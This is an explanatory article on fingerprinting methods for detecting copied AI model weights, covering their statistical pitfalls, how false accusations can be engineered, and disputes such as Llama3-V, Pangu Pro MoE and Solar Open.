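In the LeaFBench experiments of Shao and colleagues, the best white-box method detected 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, while TRAP, which needs only an API, detected 22.7%. With one copy among 1,000 suspects, a model flagged by the white-box method has about a 9% chance of being the copy, and one flagged by TRAP has about a 2% chance. The chance rises quickly if the false positive rate is lower:

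| False positive rate | Method that detects 99.2% of copies | Method that detects 22.7% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 19% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 69% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The table keeps the detection rate constant as the false positive rate falls. In practice, a stricter threshold lowers both rates, so more copies go undetected.

The false positive rate therefore matters much more than the detection rate when judging a flagged model. How the owner chose the suspect also matters. If other evidence, such as a leak by an employee, already put the probability of theft at 50%, a flag at a 1% false positive rate raises it to 99% with the better method and 96% with TRAP.

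Shao and colleagues do not cover how to choose suspects in their survey, but they mention that an owner may pick models with similar performance, functions or numbers of parameters. This probably raises the share of copies among the suspects. But it also selects the independent models that most resemble the source, so the test may wrongly flag independent models more often than it did in the benchmark.

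Researchers can't measure very low false positive rates by testing more models. If a method flags none of n independent models, the true rate could still be about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 models. The tiny p-values in some papers come from calculations instead, such as the exact test that shuffles the source model's hidden units. With a p-value of 10⁻²⁰, even one copy among a million suspects would stand out. Any remaining doubt would be about the calculation's assumptions or the other premises.

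### Why a binomial p-value can be too small

Many black-box tests count matching answers, which can overstate the evidence when the questions are similar. Suppose an independent model has a 50% chance of matching on any question, and the suspect matches on 75 of 100. If the questions are independent, the binomial distribution gives a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. But if the 100 questions are 20 questions, each in five similar wordings, and a model always matches on all five or none, the suspect has matched on 15 of 20 and the p-value is 0.02.

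Weaker correlations also matter. If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 17. As n grows, the number approaches 1/ρ, or 20 in this case, so asking thousands more questions would hardly help.

Such correlations are likely because models differ in how much they resemble the source. An independent model tends to match the source on many questions if it learned from similar data, and on few if it didn't. The tester needs to test more independent models to learn how much their matching rates vary. Repeating the questions on the same suspect only measures that suspect's matching rate more precisely.

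### What counts as an independent model

Companies that develop language models collect text from the same websites, use similar network designs and increasingly train on text written by other models. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) reports that leading models share a statistical pattern in their output, described by a Mandelbrot distribution, a formula for how frequency falls from the most common words to the rarest. The models can still be told apart, because one parameter of the formula ranged from 1.63 to 3.69 between models, with an uncertainty of at most 0.10 for each. An accuser has to compare models on such differences, because the shared pattern would make any two models look related.

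When a test compares weights, a model trained from its own random starting weights is a fair example of an independent model, even if it was trained on the same text as the source. A test that compares answers needs comparison models trained on data similar to the source's, because similar training data alone can make models answer alike. If the accuser sets the threshold using models trained on very different data, an independent model trained on much the same data as the source could exceed it.

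A match is harder to interpret when models are trained on text written by other models. Suppose someone publishes a million answers from the source model, and another developer includes them in a training set without knowing where they came from. The resulting model may repeat some of the source's unusual mistakes, even though it doesn't descend from the source's weights and its developer never queried the source. A match could then be a correct sign of imitation but poor evidence of misconduct.

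Whoever chooses the comparison models must also know their history, because tests such as LLMPrint and next-token agreement depend on models known to be unrelated to the source. In a dispute between companies that keep their training secret, the parties may disagree about which models are unrelated. The fairest comparison would be a model built like the suspect, from the same data, but without the source. Usually only the suspect's developer could train one, and for a large language model this would be too expensive.

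### How a dishonest accuser can frame an innocent model

The discussion so far assumes an honest accuser, but Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest one can prepare a fingerprint that matches models that other people train later. The attack works even if the accuser has to publish a hash of the source model and the fingerprint before the suspect model exists.

A dishonest model owner can make a false accusation using adversarial examples that fool many classifiers at once. Conferrable examples are meant to fool only the source model and models trained on its outputs, but the dishonest owner looks for images that also fool independent models. The owner trains a few such models on data similar to what a future competitor would use, then adjusts the images until all of them give the same wrong answers. Both the source and the innocent suspect then match in the judge's test. The date on the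 hash is genuine, so checking it does not expose the false claim.

Liu and colleagues attacked six schemes for image classifiers. Four plant secret responses in a model or in its answers to queries, and the other two are conferrable examples and dataset inference. The suspect models were classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for a ten-class part of ImageNet, as well as Amazon's commercial service for recognising facial features. They knew neither the design nor the training data of Amazon's model.

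Whether a false claim succeeds depends on the judge's threshold. A lenient judge sets it at the highest matching rate among some independent models, and a strict one at the lowest rate among some known copies. Liu and colleagues consider a threshold averaged over both kinds of model the most sensible. False claims succeeded in all 42 combinations of scheme and models at that threshold, and in 35 at the strict one. Six of the seven failures involved one scheme, for which the strict threshold required a perfect match.

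For conferrable examples on CIFAR-10, innocent models matched on 94% to 99% of the dishonest accuser's images, above the strict threshold of 87%. Amazon's model matched on 68%, above a strict threshold of 36%. Dataset inference was unreliable even with an honest accuser. On all three image collections, the highest-scoring independent model scored above the lowest-scoring copy.

Preparing the images for the attack also took only 9 to 19 minutes, not counting the time to train the extra models. The accuser's model can even be less accurate than the model they claim was copied from it. On CIFAR-10, an accuser with a 75% accurate model could claim one with 86.3% accuracy. The accuser mainly needs training data similar to the suspect's, so training on rare or private data may protect a model from false claims.

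Liu and colleagues argue that the attack also works against IPGuard and MetaV, but they did not test either. For language models, a similar attack seems possible with Stemma. The owner is supposed to discard exam questions that an unrelated model gets wrong in the same way as the source, but a dishonest owner could keep only those.

### False claims against white-box fingerprints

Access to the weights doesn't prevent false claims if the accuser can choose the inputs. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) compared Llama 2-7B with seven unrelated models using REEF, which measures the similarity of internal activations. The similarities were between 0.19 and 0.24 with questions from one dataset, but between 0.59 and 0.68 with sentences from another. An accuser could try several datasets and report only the one that gave the highest similarity.

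They then attacked HuRef, whose fingerprint depends on a selection of tokens. A program made random changes to the selection, kept the versions that made two models look most alike, and combined them to produce new ones. After 100 rounds, the similarity between the fingerprints of Llama 2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B had risen from 28% to 95%, though neither model had changed. HuRef's usual rule prevents this by always selecting the rarest tokens in a standard collection of text, so a judge should require that rule.

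SELF requires no choice of inputs because it uses only the attention matrices W_Q and W_K. For each of the first eight layers, it computes the 256 largest singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K. These numbers measure how strongly the matrices stretch space, and they stay the same if a thief reorders the embedding positions or changes W_Q and W_K in ways that cancel out. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences between their numbers, after rescaling each list to a standard length.

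Models derived from Llama 2-7B or Qwen2.5-7B were mostly within a distance of 21 from their source, and unrelated models were more than 34 away. A heavily pruned version of Llama 2 came closest to the threshold of 24, at 23.3. On LeaFBench, SELF detected 97.9% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold partly because it gave the highest accuracy on that benchmark, so a test on new model families would be more convincing.

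### Registration and judges' tests

A false accusation is even easier to make if the accuser can wait until a competitor releases a model. The accuser can then find inputs by querying that model, and they don't need to work on any other, so the judge can't expose them by trying them on independent models.

Registering fingerprints before a dispute prevents this. The owner sends a trusted third party the fingerprint, or a hash of it, and receives a dated record. The judge then rejects any fingerprint registered after the suspect model. When Liu and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no model with such a record. The date proves only who registered first, so if a developer publishes a model without registering it, someone else could download it, register it and later accuse the developer.

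Since registration doesn't stop an accuser who prepares transferable images in advance, Liu and colleagues suggest further protections. The judge can train several independent models and reject a fingerprint that matches them too. A persistent accuser might learn about these models by bringing many claims, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or charge for them.

The judge can also protect against false accusations by creating the fingerprint. This works well for intrinsic fingerprints, because the owner only needs to register the source model, and the judge can extract the fingerprint if a dispute arises. It doesn't work for dataset inference, since a dishonest owner could manipulate the training data beforehand.

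Innocent developers could also protect themselves by training their models to resist adversarial examples, though this takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. In one CIFAR-10 test, it lowered the false match from 94.3% to 32.5% but also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

### FIT-Print

In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to make false claims harder by changing the fingerprint. They first showed that an accuser can attack methods such as SAC, which compare patterns in two models' outputs, by using unusually easy images. All good classifiers answer these correctly with high confidence, so their outputs look alike. In three of six experiments, the attack made independent models look closer to the source than the average real copy did. In the other three, it only narrowed the gap.

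With FIT-Print, the owner chooses a target in advance, such as a 16 × 16 black-and-white logo, and registers it along with the source model and the test images. A program adjusts the images until the source model's outputs for them encode the logo's 256 bits. The test checks whether the suspect model also produces the logo, instead of comparing its outputs with the source's.

In one version, each bit comes from a pair of images, one original and one slightly altered. The tester computes the cosine similarity of the model's outputs for the two images. The bit is 1 if the similarity is at least 0.92 and −1 otherwise. Another version hides parts of an image and measures how much each part affects the model's uncertainty.

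The test flags a suspect if it gets few enough bits wrong. If an independent model produced each bit by a fair coin toss, the chance of at most d errors in k bits would be

P = (C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,d)) / 2ᵏ,

where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of k. For 256 bits and at most 80 errors, this is about one in a billion.

Both versions identified all 48 copies of four small image classifiers, including copies made by extraction and by transfer to another task. They made no false accusations in 144 comparisons with independent models. In the same experiment, SAC wrongly flagged 39.6% of the independent models, IPGuard 30.6% and MetaV 4.8%. Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest accuser who included other people's models in the search for test images. The error rates of independent models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold.

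The 144 comparisons are weaker evidence than 144 independent comparisons would be, because all the models came from the same four sources. Two-thirds of the comparisons also involved a model whose source was trained on different images (flowers instead of dogs, or the reverse), so they were not the hardest cases.

The one-in-a-billion figure also depends on the coin-toss assumption. When the tester could see only labels, independent models got an average of 36.9% of the bits wrong with the first version, not 50%. If each bit independently had that chance of being wrong, the probability of a false match would be about 3%. Correlations between the bits could raise it further. No independent model matched in this test either, but an accuser could not justify quoting the one-in-a-billion figure.

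A fixed target does not make false claims impossible either. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that it does, and Zhang and colleagues object in *SELF* that adversarial examples with a chosen result can still transfer between models, though less easily. Two of the schemes that Liu and colleagues defeated required such examples, but a chosen label for each image is easier to achieve than a particular string of 256 bits. The evidence for language models is limited to GPT-2 and BERT, two small models from before 2020, which both produced their own targets with at most 18.8% of the bits wrong.

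### Who should do the checking

Registration requires an institution that both sides trust, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that none exists yet for fingerprints. They suggest intellectual property offices or AI regulators. Either would need staff who can run the tests, and rules that set the method and the threshold before anyone brings a claim. Without such rules, an accuser could try eight methods and present only the one that gave a match.

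A sensible procedure would start with an API test and examine the weights only if there is a match. If one of 1,000 suspects is a copy, a match from TRAP raises the probability of theft from 0.1% to 2%, which is still too low for a verdict. If the best weight-based method on LeaFBench also gives a match, the probability rises to about 69%, assuming the two tests' errors are independent. A weight-based test with the same detection rate but a false positive rate of 0.01% would raise it to 99.6%.

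In *SELF*, Zhang and colleagues assume that a neutral verifier gets temporary access to the weights of both models, which they consider necessary for the kind of proof a court would need. This inspection is a serious risk for a company that keeps its model secret, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy the model in full, and the accused company may be innocent. An accuser could bring a weak claim to force a competitor to expose its weights, so the accuser's own staff shouldn't carry out the inspection.

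The verifier could work on the suspect's computers and take away only the result. The suspect could also calculate the fingerprint and hand over only those numbers. SELF's fingerprint has 4,096 numbers, far too few to reconstruct a model with billions of weights. The verifier would then have to check that the numbers came from the right model. A dishonest company could present an innocent model for inspection while its service runs the stolen one. To rule this out, the verifier could use an identity test to compare the service's answers with the inspected model's, or require hardware attestation.

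Registration carries a similar risk if the registry stores the models themselves, as FIT-Print proposes, because a thief would then find many valuable models in one place. A registry that stores only hashes would avoid that risk, and owners would have to reveal their weights only in a dispute.

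## Disputes in which fingerprints served as evidence

In three disputes over language models, the accusers had no registered fingerprint and no neutral verifier. They published their comparisons, and others could check them because the accused developers had released their models. A fourth dispute, over an image effect in a camera app, went to court.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

On May 29, 2024, three developers, two of them students at Stanford University, announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. It soon reached the top five on Hugging Face's list of trending models, according to ScheerPost's *Stanford University Team Issues Apology Over Allegations of Copying Chinese Project* (2024). China Daily reports that Chinese internet users were the first to notice that Llama3-V was copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by the company ModelBest and researchers at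 Tsinghua University.

Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that the two models had the same structure and configuration file. Developers often reuse published designs, so this was only weak evidence of copied weights. A better test used the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, Chinese texts written on bamboo strips more than 2,000 years ago. Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua said in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* that his team had scanned the slips, labelled them word by word and never published the data. Llama3-V could also read the slips, and it made the same mistakes as his team's model.

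The slips worked much like a planted fingerprint, although ModelBest had trained its model on them for another purpose. Another developer might have used scholarly sources to train a model to read them, but that model would have been unlikely to make the same errors. Nobody can calculate a p-value for the match without a count of the characters tested. Training on MiniCPM's answers could also have passed on its mistakes, but the developers would have needed images of the slips.

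The two students, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, apologised within days. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* quotes their admission that "our architecture is very similar", which falls short of admitting that they copied the weights. They said that the third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code and that they had lost contact with him. The team withdrew the model instead of defending it, and Liu took the evidence and the team's reaction as confirmation of plagiarism.

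### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released its Pangu Pro MoE model on June 30, 2025. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI published the paper by Yoon and colleagues, which accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper lists six names and a shared email address, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* describes the analysis as anonymous. Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows modified versions, so the paper mainly accused Huawei of hiding where its model came from.

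The comparison used the spread of the attention weights in each layer. The correlations between the two models were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the output matrices. The average was 0.927, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for most other pairs of models.

The average of 0.927 is not conclusive. Different models in Alibaba's Qwen family had correlations of up to 0.9. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which proposes a different weight-based fingerprint, reports that the spread measure also gives high scores to independent models, whereas AWM and HuRef give them scores near zero. In the same tests, seven pairs of related Qwen models scored at least 0.997 on the spread measure. Pangu's lower score could mean that it is independent, or that Huawei started from Qwen and then trained it heavily. Huawei reported using 13 trillion tokens.

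HonestAGI later added more comparisons. Qwen models up to version 2.5 add stored numbers called biases to their queries, keys and values, a practice most other open models have dropped. Yoon and colleagues found that Pangu has these biases too, with the same jump in the early layers. Huawei could have copied the use of biases without copying the weights, but this makes the matching jump harder to explain. HonestAGI also said that people claiming to work on Huawei's team had confirmed the accusation, but acknowledged that it couldn't verify their identities.

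Critics also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as Zhang Xinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied on July 5 that Huawei had made Pangu by training another company's model further, and said Huawei had built it entirely on its own Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang Yushuo, 2025) quotes the lab as saying that some basic components used code from other open-source language models, with the required copyright notices.

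That is a reasonable explanation for the notice, because a developer can reuse the code that runs a model and still train the weights from scratch. But it doesn't explain why the weights are similar.

In August 2025, a much stronger analysis of the weights appeared. Ruichong Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, an early version of the paper on MDIR, compared the embeddings of the 101,486 tokens that Pangu and Qwen have in common. After calculating the rotation between the two sets, he looked for the best one-to-one pairing of their positions. Adding up the rotation's entries for the paired positions gives a total c, and the p-value is at most about

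n! × exp(−c²/2),

where n is the number of positions. The factor n! is the number of possible pairings, and it corrects for having picked the best one.

For these models n is 5,120, which is also the highest possible value of c. By this formula, a value of about 280 for c would be unremarkable. Zhang found 3,862, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻³²²²³⁷³. He warns that numerical errors could make the result look far more significant than it is, in a bad case by doubling c. But even if the true value of c were half as large, the p-value would still be about 10⁻⁷⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The attention and feed-forward weights also matched.

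Whether the formula's assumption holds matters more than the number of zeros. The formula treats the rotation between two independent models as random, which might be wrong if similar training data led to similar embeddings. Zhang tested this by training small models of 291 million weights. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds did not match. Neither did two pairs of large models from different developers, Llama 3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3 with Kimi K2.

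Small models that shared a random seed matched even when Zhang trained them on different data. But a shared seed is unlikely to explain the match between Pangu and Qwen, because they divide text into different tokens. Even with the same seed, the tokens they have in common would probably have started from different random values.

MDIR can't show which model came first, so Zhang relies on release dates. Pangu Pro MoE came out about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B. The two could also have a common ancestor. Zhang found that Qwen2.5-7B shares weights with the older Qwen2-7B, so Pangu might derive from a close relative of Qwen2.5-14B rather than the model itself.

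Zhang's conclusion contradicts Huawei's denial. His analysis is strong evidence that Huawei did not train all of Pangu's weights from scratch, but the correlation of 0.927 alone would not be enough to establish this. Neither result shows who decided to reuse the weights or what the rest of the team knew, although Yoon and colleagues accuse Huawei of deliberately misleading the public. Early checkpoints and training logs would be the best evidence in Huawei's defence.

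### Solar Open and the normalisation weights

Upstage, a South Korean company, used that kind of evidence when it faced a similar accusation six months later. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project that required them to train their models from scratch.

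KoreaTechDesk reports that Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the models' normalisation weights. These weights scale the values in each normalisation step. They usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive, so any two sets of them have a high cosine similarity.

For example, suppose one model has the gains (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and another has (1.1, 0.8, 1.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.987, although the ups and downs in the two lists are unrelated. Subtracting each list's average leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. The result is the Pearson correlation, the usual measure of whether two lists vary together.

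Upstage answered the next day with a public presentation. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 watched online. Kim called the similarity a statistical illusion. In Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he compared Ko's argument to opening two English dictionaries and finding their contents alike. Ko apologised on January 3, saying he had gone public before checking the analysis further.

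Ko's company then published a correction. In Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, the comparison includes INTELLECT-3, a model that its developer fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's independently developed Phi-3.5-MoE:

| Pair | Relation | Cosine similarity of gains | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Source and derived model | About 1.00 | About 1.00 |
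| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the layer | 0.01 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | About 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Independent | About 0.99 | 0.02 |

The original measure could not distinguish Solar from Phi. Solar's layers were also almost as similar to GLM's layers at other depths (0.940 on average) as to those at the same depth (0.950), whereas each layer of a copy should match the source's layer at the same depth. To check that INTELLECT-3 was a fair example of a derived model, Sionic AI tested whether fine-tuning had changed its gains. Fine-tuning had changed up to 96% of the gains in the early layers, but only slightly.

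The low correlation alone doesn't show that Upstage trained its model independently. A thief who reorders the embedding positions also has to reorder the gains, which would bring the correlation close to zero. The gains also make up fewer than 200,000 of the model's 100 billion weights. Sionic AI acknowledges that comparing gains can't establish whether one model derives from another, and recommends REEF and HuRef, which would detect a reordered copy. Upstage's logs and checkpoints are better evidence of independence than the low correlation, though Liu and colleagues point out that training records can be forged.

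Ko maintained some of his criticism. Asia Business Daily reports that his original analysis is no longer online, but that he wrote another post about the models' token embeddings. He had found that their values were distributed almost identically in the two models, which he attributed to the models' similar design and training code. He claimed that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without disclosing this from the start. Kim argued that a developer may borrow ideas for a model's architecture and still train it from scratch, as long as the weights are new. The accusation about the weights had failed within three days, and the remaining disagreement was about credit for code.

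### The Beijing ruling on Douyin's image model

Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, had a model that turned photos of people into comic-style portraits. China IP Law Update reports that Douyin trained it on characters artists drew by hand. Douyin sued a company called Yiruike over a similar effect in Yiruike's B612 camera app.

On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on appeal. It found that Yiruike had unlawfully put the architecture and parameters (the weights) of Douyin's model into its own app, according to MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025). China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) quotes the judgment as holding that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests protected under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law". OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026)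 describes the case as the first in China to protect models in this way.

According to National Law Review, the court protected the model under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law rather than copyright law. Article 2 is a general rule that businesses must compete fairly and in good faith, so an owner who uses it doesn't have to show that a model's parameters are a creative work. But the rule protects a business against unfair conduct by another business, so it would probably not help a group like HonestAGI, which had no model of its own at stake. The result might also have been different for a model like Qwen2.5-14B, whose owner lets others modify and reuse it.

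National Law Review shows the two companies' portraits side by side, along with one from Baidu, another Chinese company. Similar portraits alone would be weak evidence of copying, because several apps offer this effect and their developers may train on similar drawings. The court's finding about the architecture and parameters therefore matters more to model owners. The legal reports mention no fingerprint test, threshold or error rate. An owner can cite the ruling to argue that Chinese law protects a model's weights, but not that a court has accepted a correlation like HonestAGI's or a p-value like Zhang's as proof of copying.
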